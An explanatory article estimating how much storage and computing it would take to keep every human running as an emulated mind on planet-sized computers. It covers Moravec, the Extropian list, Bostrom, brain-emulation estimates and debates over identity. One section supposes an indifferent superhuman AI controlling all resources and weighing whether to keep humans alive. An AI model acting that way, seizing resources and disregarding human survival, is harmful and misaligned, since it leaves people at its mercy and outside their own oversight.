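# The cost of keeping uploaded human minds running in a civilization with planet-sized computers

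## What the claim says and where it came from

An emulated mind, also called an upload, is a particular person's mind run as software. A machine would scan the brain in enough detail to record how its cells connect and respond to one another, and a computer would then simulate those cells so that the program reacts as the person would have. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and in 2026 the technology is still almost entirely theoretical. Some writers on the far future expect a mature civilization to develop it and also to build computers the size of planets. If they are right about both, it seems to follow that the civilization could keep every living human running, each in a virtual world, with a negligible part of its resources.

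How negligible is a matter of arithmetic. The quantity to work out is the upkeep share:

upkeep share = (number of minds × cost per mind, world included) ÷ total supply

Running an uploaded mind requires simulating the brain and also a body and surroundings, since a person needs something to see and touch. The share of a resource this uses is the amount required divided by the civilization's total supply. The resource is usually computing speed, but the same calculation works for energy or storage, and the results can differ. A population of uploads might use a trillionth of a civilization's memory and a millionth of its power, in which case power would be the tighter limit.

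### Units and machines

The quantities are too large or too small for ordinary number words, so the literature uses powers of ten. 10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, or a million billion, and 10^-15 is one divided by that. Multiplying adds the exponents and dividing subtracts them. If 10^10 people (the present population, rounded up) each need 10^3 units of a resource, and the civilization has 10^30 units, the upkeep share is 10^-17. A factor of ten is called an "order of magnitude", and people who make these estimates tend not to worry about being wrong by a few of them, because the share can stay tiny anyway. If each person needed a thousand times as much, the share would be 10^-14, which as a fraction of today's world economy is about one dollar a year.

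Computing speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. One high-end AI chip already exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s. Older texts use instructions per second, or millions of instructions per second (MIPS). These are different units, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer with roughly the mass or size of a planet. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the futurist Anders Sandberg (1999) described it as a computing system "on the planetary scale or beyond" and explained a conflict in its design. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a fast machine should be compact to shorten the delays between its parts. But nearly all computing gives off heat, and a compact machine is hard to cool.

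Larger designs are built around a star. A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a cloud of collectors that captures most of a star's light. A matrioshka brain uses that light for computing, in shells nested like Russian dolls. The innermost shell absorbs starlight, computes with it and sheds the energy as heat. The next shell out is cooler, so it can draw useful work from that heat before shedding its own heat to an even cooler shell.

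### From Moravec to the simulation argument

The biogerontologist George M. Martin discussed moving minds into machines as early as 1971, but later writers drew mostly on the version by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) imagined a robot surgeon opening a conscious patient's skull and modelling a clump of about a hundred neurons on a nearby computer. The patient can press a button to switch from the neurons to the model. Once the patient is satisfied that pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves to the next, until the whole mind is in the computer.

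In *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from the book *Mind Children*, the computer has a control labelled "speed" that lets the uploaded patient think a thousand times faster. The program can also run as several copies at once, or be stored as a backup on something like magnetic tape. In the formula, turning up the speed multiplies the cost per mind, copying multiplies the number of minds, and a person on tape needs storage and almost nothing else. The total cost for "every living human" therefore also depends on how fast each person runs and how many copies of them there are.

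A few years later, Moravec (1992) came close to the claim itself in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. He estimated that a human brain would fit in less than 10^15 bits and allowed a thousand times as much for a body and its immediate surroundings, which makes 10^18 bits per person. He put the solar system at about 10^56 atoms and supposed that a hundred atoms could hold one bit. That gives 10^54 bits, enough for 10^30 cities of a million people each. Moravec did not work out what share a given population would use, but by his figures eight billion people would fill a little under 10^-26 of the space. His count of atoms includes the Sun. The planets together hold roughly a hundred times fewer, so the share would be nearer 10^-24 for a civilization that left its star alone. These figures also cover only storing a mind, which is much easier than running it.

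The idea of a planet-sized computer developed among the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who debated by email through the 1990s. An early participant recalls in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that people first discussed Jupiter brains, matrioshka brains and "computronium", matter rearranged to compute as well as possible, on their mailing list. It is not entirely clear who coined "Jupiter brain". The computer scientist Robert Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Meme trace*, thought it was probably Perry Metzger. He was replying to Sandberg, who had traced the origin to Keith Henson's idea of converting Jupiter into computers that would run versions of Henson. According to Bradbury, Henson claimed no ownership of the idea. If Sandberg remembered correctly, the machine was meant to host human minds from the start.

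In October 1998 the list argued about whether a Jupiter brain would be any good. A poster called den Otter had written that tiny posthumans would stand no chance against one. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, replied that the fair comparison was with a group of tiny posthumans of the same total cost. Jupiter weighs about 10^30 grams, so he compared one Jupiter brain with 10^30 beings of a gram each. Another poster, Mark Grant, objected that such a brain would think slowly because light takes nearly a second to cross it. Den Otter (1998), in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, quotes Grant as doubting that Jupiter-sized brains would ever be very useful, except to "run trillions of uploads in one shared reality".

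Grant meant this as a concession, but running uploads is the task for which the delay matters least. A single mind spread over a whole planet has to wait for signals to cross it. An upload occupies a tiny part of the machine, so it meets long delays only when it talks to people on the other side, and half a second is a tolerable lag on a telephone call. Hanson's remark is a more serious difficulty for the claim, because whatever mass goes to the uploads could have gone to something else. Sandberg expected competition to drive a civilization's computing up to the limits of physics and technology, which would leave little of it idle.

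The first estimates of the available computing power differed by a factor of around ten billion, even though the higher one was for a planet and the lower one for a machine built around a star. Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: Jupiter brain substrate*, took an estimate of how much a cubic centimetre of molecular-scale computer could do, assumed such computers filled a tenth of a Jupiter-sized ball, and got 10^35 times the computing power of a human brain. Seven weeks later, Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, announced the name "matrioshka brain" for the star-based design and credited it with between 10^15 and 10^16 times the thought capacity of the entire human population. With about six billion people alive at the time, that is something like 10^25 brains.

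Energy explains most of the gap. Brown multiplied volume by density, wrote that he had no handy estimate of how much power the computer would use, and suggested putting a black hole in the middle. Bradbury started from the output of a star and asked how much of it computers could use. He thought a single shell might use about 30 percent and nested shells 80 to 90 percent, while a solid body the size of Jupiter would melt if it took in a star's power. His starting point is much safer, and it still supports the claim. His ratio implies that all of humanity, thinking at its ordinary pace, would take up at most 10^-15 of a matrioshka brain, not counting the computing needed for the virtual worlds. Bradbury gave the ratio in his message without deriving it. A long manuscript on the design, *Matrioshka Brains*, followed two weeks later; it had grown out of discussions of Jupiter brains in late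 1997.

Nick Bostrom brought the idea into academic philosophy in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). His simulation argument concerns "ancestor-simulations", detailed re-creations of a civilization's own past with conscious people in them. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations like ours survive to technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations care to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. The argument works only if a mature civilization could run enormous numbers of these simulations, so Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain and a convincing world, and the power a planet-sized computer could supply. He concluded that the civilization would need only "a minute fraction of its resources".

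Those are the quantities needed to calculate the upkeep share, and later writers could reuse them unchanged. But an ancestor-simulation takes a fixed total of operations, while upkeep requires computation for as long as the people live. Bostrom's simulators can also simplify anything their subjects won't notice, and edit the memories of anyone who does notice. A civilization keeping people alive for their own sake would presumably hesitate to edit their memories.

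### A benevolent host and an indifferent one

People use the claim in two different situations. In the first, the computers belong to a civilization that wishes its human founders well. The question is then whether it can spare the resources for their upkeep, and the share need not be astronomically small. Many states today spend several percent of their national income on pensions, so a civilization that cared about its founders could presumably spare one percent for them, and would hardly need to debate a share of 10^-15.

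In the second situation, the computers belong to an AI that cares little or nothing for humans. The argument is that it might spare them anyway because keeping them running takes so little of its resources. This depends much more on the number being small than the first situation does, because those resources must matter less to the AI than whatever slight reason it has to keep anyone alive. An AI with no such reason would gain nothing by giving up even 10^-20 of its resources. Whether a slight reason is likely is a dispute about the motives of AI systems, and better estimates of computing power will not settle it.

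Both attitudes had appeared on the Extropians list by March 1999. The list used "Power" to mean a vastly superhuman intelligence. In the thread *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, one poster called any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat, because its behaviour would be unpredictable and people would be "100% at its mercy". Another replied that trusting in a Power's benevolence was a better bet than runaway nanotechnology.

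Moravec's 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* fits neither situation neatly. In it, uploaded humans and AI programs trade work for memory and computing time, and those that cannot cover their own upkeep shrink and disappear or merge with others. Moravec expected humans to do badly because they need a simulated body and need all data presented as something they can see or handle. He estimated that the body and surroundings take a thousand times as much storage as the brain. An AI of equal intelligence needs none of this. A human is therefore a vanishingly small part of this economy but far more expensive than a competitor who does the same work, and the upkeep share measures only the first of these. Yet the essay ends with superhuman minds so powerful that they replay all of human history many times while spending "only an infinitesimal fraction of their energy" on the human past. Moravec thus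 held both that humans would be almost free to run and that they might well fail to earn their upkeep.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Any calculation of an upkeep share assumes that software can emulate a person. This assumption is partly technical, because a scan has to capture whatever makes a particular brain work as it does, and nobody yet knows how much detail that requires. It is also about identity, since the claim is that the same people go on living. Moravec defended "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever machinery carries it. He contrasted it with "body identity", on which an upload is a new person with someone else's memories. The essay *Pattern Identity* calls the question of whether a mind can be transferred, rather than just copied, the fiercest controversy about uploading. Someone who holds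 the body identity view can accept every number in the calculation and still deny that running the uploads would keep any of the original people alive.

Moravec's view also affects how minds are counted. He holds that two copies of a person are one person at the moment of copying, so deleting either loses nothing, but that after both have run for a year they are two people and deleting one is murder. A host that accepted this view could store as many spare copies as it liked, but each copy it ran would soon become another person to keep.

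The other assumption is that the emulation is conscious, and so can benefit. Bostrom assumes substrate-independence, the thesis that the right computational processes produce experience whether they run on neurons or on silicon. He needs only a limited version of it, in which copying the structure of a brain's computation in fine detail, "such as on the level of individual synapses" (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), would produce experience. The thesis need not be a necessary truth or imply that any program that behaves like a human is conscious. He grants that chemicals smaller than a synapse play a part in thought and learning, but supposes that they affect experience only through their influence on the computation. If a faithful emulation has to simulate the chemistry molecule by molecule, each mind requires many orders of magnitude more computation.

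## How much computing one emulated mind needs

Nobody has run a human mind on a computer, so the computing power it needs can only be estimated. Estimates start from something measurable, such as a piece of nerve tissue that engineers know how to imitate, or the number of connections in the brain. They range from about 10^13 to 10^30 FLOP/s, partly because they are estimates of different things. Several of the best-known figures are for a machine that can do whatever a human can do. An uploaded mind has to remain a particular person, which may require simulating a good deal of biology that such a machine could skip.

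### Scaling up from the retina

One method scales up from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina processes roughly ten images a second, and about a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying signals about edges and movement in one patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared this with robot vision programs, which take about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. At 100 instructions each, a million detections ten times a second take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second.

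The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least reliable. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier version in which he scaled up by number of neurons instead of by size and got 10^13. The two ratios differ because neurons are packed more densely in some regions than in others. The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume. Either way, the estimate depends on the rest of the brain being as easy to imitate as a retina.

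Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed this and other methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He gave the retina fairly little weight because the rest of the brain may work differently, and because it is unclear how much computing would reproduce everything a retina does. Moravec counted only edge and motion detection. Some later neural network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers.

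### Counting signals

The other classic method counts the brain's signals, regardless of what the tissue does with them. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to its synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate and by the operations needed to handle one signal gives the whole brain's speed in operations per second. Bostrom used this method in his paper on the simulation argument to estimate 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second.

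Newer estimates are similar. The brain has around 1.7 × 10^14 synapses, and an average neuron fires perhaps once a second. If each signal takes 100 operations, the total is 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second. The forecasting project AI Impacts (2015) estimated that between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10^14 signals cross the brain's connections each second, and converted this into 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The conversion assumes that brains do as much arithmetic per signal as computers do, which the project had not investigated.

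Carlsmith found it plausible that a model of the brain's mechanisms would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to perform the brain's tasks. He thought 10^15 would probably be enough, given the right software, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. The 10^21 figure relies on an argument about energy. Erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If each operation in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, though several of the experts he consulted were confident in arguments of this kind.

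Carlsmith also noticed that experts' estimates depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it needs more detail. Others start with all the brain's biochemistry and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Neuroscientists can't yet provide either kind of evidence, so experts can agree on the data and still reach very different estimates. Carlsmith cites a study in which Jonas and Kording tested the field's methods on a system that people fully understand, a simulation of an old microprocessor called the 6502. Using standard neuroscientific analyses, they found structure in the data but no meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

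In 2026 these figures are mostly of historical interest, and they are poorly suited to estimating upkeep. Moravec estimated the computing needed to match human behaviour, and Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to match the brain's performance on tasks. Software could do both without containing anybody's memories. It is safer to treat 10^15 as what a very efficient emulation might need, if someone found a way to make one.

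### The level of detail sets the price

The *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any method, while an emulation produces them through inner steps that match the brain's, down to a chosen level of detail. The amount of computing an emulation needs depends on that level.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the roadmap's estimates for three levels of detail: 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for electrophysiology, which tracks the electrical currents through each cell's membrane, and 10^25 for the metabolome, which adds the cell's chemistry. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the roadmap's full range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. The highest estimate is 10^15 times the lowest, so if a civilization's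 humans used 10^-15 of its computing at the lowest estimate, they would use all of it at the highest.

A 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues illustrates the top of the range. It modeled only one of the chemical pathways inside a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse typically sits. Following about a thousand molecules for ten seconds of biological time took around 2,400 hours on one processor core, so running the simulation in real time would take about 860,000 cores. If each core does 10^10 operations a second, simulating that pathway at every synapse in the brain would take roughly 10^30 FLOP/s.

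Hardly anyone expects to run a mind that way. Experts at the workshop behind the roadmap leaned towards the electrophysiology level. Zanichelli and colleagues think that only experiments can show how much detail an emulation needs. They list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things that might matter.

### A detailed model, worked through

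Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needed for two models that span much of current practice. The simpler one treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates the currents in each with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. It also models how synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with repeated use. The program advances 0.1 milliseconds at a time, so each simulated second takes 10,000 steps.

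The detailed model needs about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, with 98 percent of it going to synapses. Each synapse takes about 8 operations per step, or 80,000 a second, and there are 1.7 × 10^14 of them. A neuron takes far more, about 3.5 million operations a second, but the 86 billion neurons together add only 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Most of that effort is wasted. If a neuron fires once a second, then in 9,999 steps out of 10,000 nothing arrives at the synapses it feeds. Between spikes the state of a synapse simply decays along a known curve. A program can therefore leave a synapse alone until the next spike arrives, and then work out in one go where the curve has got to. That takes about 100 operations. Programmers call this event-driven simulation, and it changes the bill as follows:

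| | Updating everything at every step (FLOP/s) | Updating synapses only when a spike arrives (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Neurons | 3.0 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Total | 1.4 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^17 |

The theoretical saving is 44-fold, but tracking spikes and sending them between chips reduces this, so 10-fold to 50-fold is more realistic. Allowing the emulation to learn roughly doubles the work, but storing most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 roughly cancels this by letting a chip do about twice as many operations. One mind running in real time therefore needs about 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

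This is the best-grounded figure available for a model with real biological detail, but it is less certain than the narrow range suggests. Once the synapses need little computing, the neurons account for most of the total, and nobody knows whether five compartments per neuron are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues say highly detailed models might need hundreds. With 500 compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would cancel the entire reduction in computing. They also warn that event-driven methods lose much of their advantage in dense networks where many cells fire at once.

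### Memory runs out first

A computer must also hold the mind in memory that its processors can reach quickly. The detailed model keeps about 16 bytes for each synapse, or 2.7 petabytes in total (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes), and learning roughly doubles this to 5 petabytes. Storing some of the numbers in 16 bits cuts the total to about 3.5 petabytes. Nvidia's H100 AI chip, a common yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one mind would fill about 40,000 of these chips.

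Pruning synapses could reduce the number of chips needed. A minority of the brain's synapses account for most of its synaptic strength, and if an emulation could do without the weakest half or more, 10,000 to 20,000 chips might be enough. Nobody has tested this on a biologically detailed brain model. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, and the full range of estimates runs from $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The arithmetic alone would need only about 5,000 chips. The rest would be needed for their memory, and most of their calculating power would go unused.

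Event-driven simulation matters even more for moving data than it does for arithmetic. A program that updates every synapse at every step has to read 2.7 petabytes ten thousand times a second, which would take about nine million H100s. Memory has long been a problem for brain modellers. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who built a very large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapse strengths. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step instead of storing it.

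Memory and the links between chips have been falling further behind computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has tripled every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. In their comparison of two supercomputers, El Capitan (2024) is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator (2004) but has only 540 times the memory. El Capitan, with 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, is about the right size for one emulated person.

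Hardware also limits how fast an emulation can run. With 20,000 chips, it could reach perhaps five times real time. At that speed, each 0.1-millisecond step has to finish in 20 microseconds, and the neurons' arithmetic alone takes 11. At a hundred times real time, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. This sort of machine therefore could not make an uploaded patient think a thousand times faster, as the dial in Moravec's story does.

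One emulated mind needs up to about 10^18 operations a second and a few petabytes of memory close to the processors. These quantities are more useful here than the dollar figures, which assume rented H100s and are a poor guide to what a civilization with planet-sized computers would pay. Purpose-built hardware could put the memory and the arithmetic in the same place, as the brain does.

### What computers have run so far

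Computers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The largest is the Digital Twin Brain, published by Lu and colleagues in 2024, which had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics chips. Its neurons were simple threshold units. Its wiring came from brain scans that average over blocks of tissue three millimetres across, so it did not reproduce any person's actual connections between neurons. Lu and colleagues tuned the network until its activity resembled a person's brain scans during a visual task. Its predictions of how people would rate the emotional content of pictures then correlated with their real ratings at 0.655.

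Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation ran 65 to 118.8 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. An earlier simulation of the human cerebellum alone, with 68 billion neurons on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer, ran 578 times slower than real time. The roadmap had given 2019 as the earliest year in which a supercomputer could meet the demands of a spiking network the size of a human brain. In 2024, a simplified network with under a third of the brain's synapses still took up to about two minutes to simulate one second.

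Small animals are a better test of whether the models are right, because simulating their brains takes little computing. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. A simulation of its brain fits easily on one modern graphics chip. Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. The most advanced version in 2026, BAAIWorm, has a simulated body and reproduces basic movement, but it can't learn and doesn't represent any individual worm.

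In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Models built on it correctly predict which neurons respond during feeding and grooming. ZAPBench is now a standard test for models of the larval zebrafish, which is transparent enough for researchers to record most of its brain at once. The test gives a model ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons, and the model has to predict the next thirty seconds. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece of brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues rated the published simulations on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

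Researchers can't yet emulate a worm because they don't know enough about how its cells behave, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. More computing power will not solve this. Any estimate of the computing needed to emulate a human assumes a level of detail that has not yet been enough for a worm. The missing facts might take little computing to simulate, so the estimate isn't necessarily too low, but there is good reason not to trust it to within a factor of ten.

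### What frozen synapses leave out

Both of the models whose computing needs Zanichelli and colleagues estimated leave out long-term learning. Neither includes the lasting changes in synaptic strength that store memories, or the growth of new connections. Synapses in the detailed model change with use for only a few seconds, and those in the simpler model don't change at all. An emulation like this could perhaps hold a short conversation, but it would remember none of it, and its behaviour might stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. It would be close to useless for keeping a person alive indefinitely.

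Simulating learning seems to take little extra computing if the usual models of it are right. One well-studied rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. The program only has to apply this rule when neurons fire, so it takes about 10^16 FLOP/s across the brain. Rules that track the calcium inside each synapse need more, perhaps as much as simulating the synapses themselves. Growth and pruning happen over days, so they add very little. Doubling both the computation and the memory would cover most of what learning requires.

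Nobody knows whether those rules hold outside the laboratory. To check them, researchers would have to watch individual synapses in a working brain for days, but the methods that can resolve a synapse in fine detail destroy the tissue. Lasting memory also depends on genes switching on and cells making new proteins, which the simple rules leave out. Memory also seems sensitive to small chemical changes. Benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, lack of sleep disrupts their storage, and changing one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think.

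Moment-to-moment thinking withstands damage better than learning does, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would therefore probably start out as a recognizable person and then drift. Because uploads are expected to live very long lives, this drift could matter more than any error in the original scan.

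Finding the right rules might take molecular simulations that need enormous amounts of computing, but a civilization would have to find them only once. If the rules then reduce to a few extra numbers per synapse, everyone's emulation can use them with little extra computing. Running a mind would take much more computing only if there is no such shortcut and the chemistry of each synapse has to be simulated all the time.

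### Distilling a mind into a smaller one

AI developers often train a small neural network to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. The same might work for an emulation. Engineers would run the full version, record what it does, and train a network to behave the same way with much less computing. If the brain's abilities require roughly Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, this could reduce the computing needed by as much as a thousandfold. It would probably also reduce the memory needed, but by an unknown amount.

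How well this works depends on the small network's training data. If the brain divides neatly into regions, and the trainers can record every spike that enters and leaves each one, they have a vast amount of data and can train the pieces separately. They have far less if they can record only what the person says and does. Zanichelli and colleagues give the extreme case of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

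Copying the next few seconds of a person's behaviour is probably feasible. Copying how their beliefs and attachments would change over ten years is much harder, because the trainers may need examples of such changes. To get them, they would have to run the computationally demanding emulation through years of experience, probably several times with different events. If emulations are conscious, those runs would be lives, and somebody would have to decide what happens to the people in them afterwards. The computing needed would be negligible when spread over a very long future, but the moral concern would be harder to dismiss.

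### Whether the cheaper version is still the person

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested using the brain's own noise to decide how closely an emulation has to match the original. A brain never responds in exactly the same way twice, so an emulation is close enough if it differs from the original by less than the original varies from one trial to the next. The test is practical, but it covers only what observers can measure, so it does not settle whether the emulation is conscious or whether it is the same person.

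In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) argues for what Bostrom assumed, that the right organization produces experience in silicon as well as in neurons. His opponents hold that consciousness is essentially biological, which would mean that no upload is conscious. Chalmers admits that nobody can explain how silicon could be conscious, but points out that nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness either.

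Chalmers's main argument starts from a gradual replacement like the one Moravec's robot surgeon carries out, with computing elements that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying that they are conscious. If consciousness were lost along the way, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished when one component was replaced, that replacement could be divided into smaller and smaller steps, until swapping a single neuron or something smaller would have to end the person's consciousness. Fading is hardly more plausible, since it would leave a person with half their experience gone who sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most likely stays throughout, and that a full upload would have it too.

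Chalmers's gradual replacement argument gives more support to a detailed emulation than to a distilled one that needs less computing. The argument requires an element that perfectly duplicates the behaviour of each neuron, and of anything smaller that turns out to matter, but a distilled network has no parts that correspond to neurons. One could still replace a whole region, such as the visual cortex, with a distilled version, and the person might behave as before. But if an opponent says that visual experience vanished at that moment, Chalmers can't reply by dividing the swap into ten smaller ones, because nothing inside the new region matches a tenth of the old one. The distilled mind might still be conscious, but supporting that claim would require a different argument. Outward behaviour can't settle the question, because the network was trained to behave like a conscious person.

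Chalmers is less sure about identity. The main objection to uploading is that an upload is at best a copy. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts an upload. Most people would say that the biological Dave is still Dave and keeps his house and friends, while the upload is somebody new. If that is right, it is hard to see how destroying the biological Dave during the scan could turn the copy into him. Some philosophers add that a person is a particular thing, like a single copy of a book, whereas a program is more like the text, which can exist in any number of copies.

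Against this, Chalmers imagines replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single month seems to kill Dave, so he seems to survive them all. The process could then be sped up to take hours or minutes, with no obvious point at which it becomes fatal. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He is inclined to think they would also survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one. The slow method would take more resources to transfer the person, but no more to run them afterwards.

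The level of detail matters again under psychological theories of identity, on which a person survives through continuity of memory and character. A less detailed emulation can preserve the person only in part. Wrong learning rules would slowly turn it into somebody else, and a distilled copy might lose memories that never came up in training. More computing would make the match closer. Under biological theories, which are close to what Moravec called body identity, a molecule-by-molecule emulation at 10^30 FLOP/s is no more the original person than a distilled one at 10^15.

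In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent towards a biological one. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a teleporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter. On that question, 38 percent leaned towards calling the result survival and 31 percent towards calling it death.

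## Storing minds, pausing them and running them slowly

A running emulated mind needs both memory and computing, but a paused one is a file and needs only memory. Its keeper can copy it, move it, or leave it for a thousand years and then restart it from the moment it stopped.

### The size of the file

The five-compartment emulation with learning takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. Nearly all of this data describes synapses, recording where each one sends its signal, how strong the connection is, and how recent activity has changed it. The size would be very different at other levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the 2008 roadmap's storage range of 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits, or about 0.6 petabytes to 1.4 trillion petabytes, which puts 3 to 5 petabytes near the bottom.

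The scan used to create an emulation takes much more storage than the emulation itself. Imaging a 1,200-cubic-centimetre brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres produces 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. At two bytes per voxel, the images take 2.4 × 10^21 bytes, 600,000 times as much as a 4-petabyte mind.

The images are so large because a microscope records everything, including the insides of cells and the fluid between them. They contain about seven million voxels for every synapse in the brain, while the emulation needs only a few numbers for each synapse. Existing compression methods shrink such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. This leaves 19 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes), still nearly 5,000 times the size of the finished mind. Using 30 colours to label different molecules would make the scan 30 times larger.

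Zanichelli and colleagues think that early projects should keep enough raw image data to show the small structures inside cells, in case a faithful emulation needs them. Scanning destroys the brain, so if an emulation that seemed to work later turned out to lack something, the images would be the only remaining source of the missing detail.

### An archive of everyone

An archive of eight billion people at 4 petabytes each would hold 3.2 × 10^25 bytes. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the global datasphere at 1.75 to 2 × 10^23 bytes in 2024, so the archive would be 160 to 180 times as large. This ratio understates the shortfall in storage, because the datasphere includes all the data that people and machines create or copy during a year, and they keep only a fraction of it. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes (1.6 × 10^22 bytes) for all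 the world's digital storage in 2025, and the archive would need about 2,000 times that.

With denser storage, the archive's 2.6 × 10^26 bits would fit in 51 litres, about the volume of a car's fuel tank. Sandberg describes a scheme by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, in which a bit depends on whether a particular carbon atom in a long molecule has a hydrogen or a fluorine atom attached. Drexler allowed about ten atoms per bit, including some room for packing and reading devices, which Sandberg converts to around 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, each person's stored mind would be a speck a fifth of a millimetre across. Nobody can build this yet, but the density is not far-fetched, since DNA stores a bit in about 32 atoms.

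A more cautious archive that also kept everyone's compressed scan would take up about 240 cubic metres, the volume of a small house, or about three Olympic swimming pools if the scans included all 30 colours. At the top of the roadmap's range, a single mind would fill 2.2 cubic metres, and all eight billion would fill a cube 2.6 kilometres on a side. Sandberg's design for a planet-sized computer, which he called Zeus, could hold up to 10^47 bits. An archive with 4 petabytes per mind would use about 3 × 10^-21 of that, and the largest version about a billionth. The claim that the cost is negligible is therefore much better supported for storage than for computing.

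### What it takes to keep a file

Zanichelli and colleagues allow two to three times the basic storage for backups, which is reasonable for a laboratory. An archive meant to last for ages would need perhaps more copies, kept far enough apart that no single disaster could destroy them all. Its keepers would also have to preserve the emulation software, since the synapse data is useless without it.

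Heat can also corrupt stored bits. Sandberg treats each bit as sitting in an energy well, like a marble in a bowl. The chance that heat knocks it out is proportional to e^(-E/kT), where E is the depth of the well, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For a well of 10^-19 joules, roughly the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is about 3 × 10^-11 at room temperature. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, it is so small that heat no longer causes errors. Sandberg suggested that a civilization with a Dyson shell might keep cold, planet-sized stores in orbit outside the shell and do the processing in the shell itself.

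Cold storage doesn't prevent errors caused by cosmic rays or software bugs. Correcting these errors erases information, which must release some heat, but the minimum is tiny. In one example, Sandberg assumes an error rate of 10^-6 per bit per second, so that each bit fails about every 12 days, a very high rate by present standards. Correcting the errors in all eight billion minds would then release at least 0.7 watts at room temperature. Real equipment would use far more than the minimum, and machines would also have to find and replace worn-out parts, but Sandberg expected correction and repair to need only modest energy.

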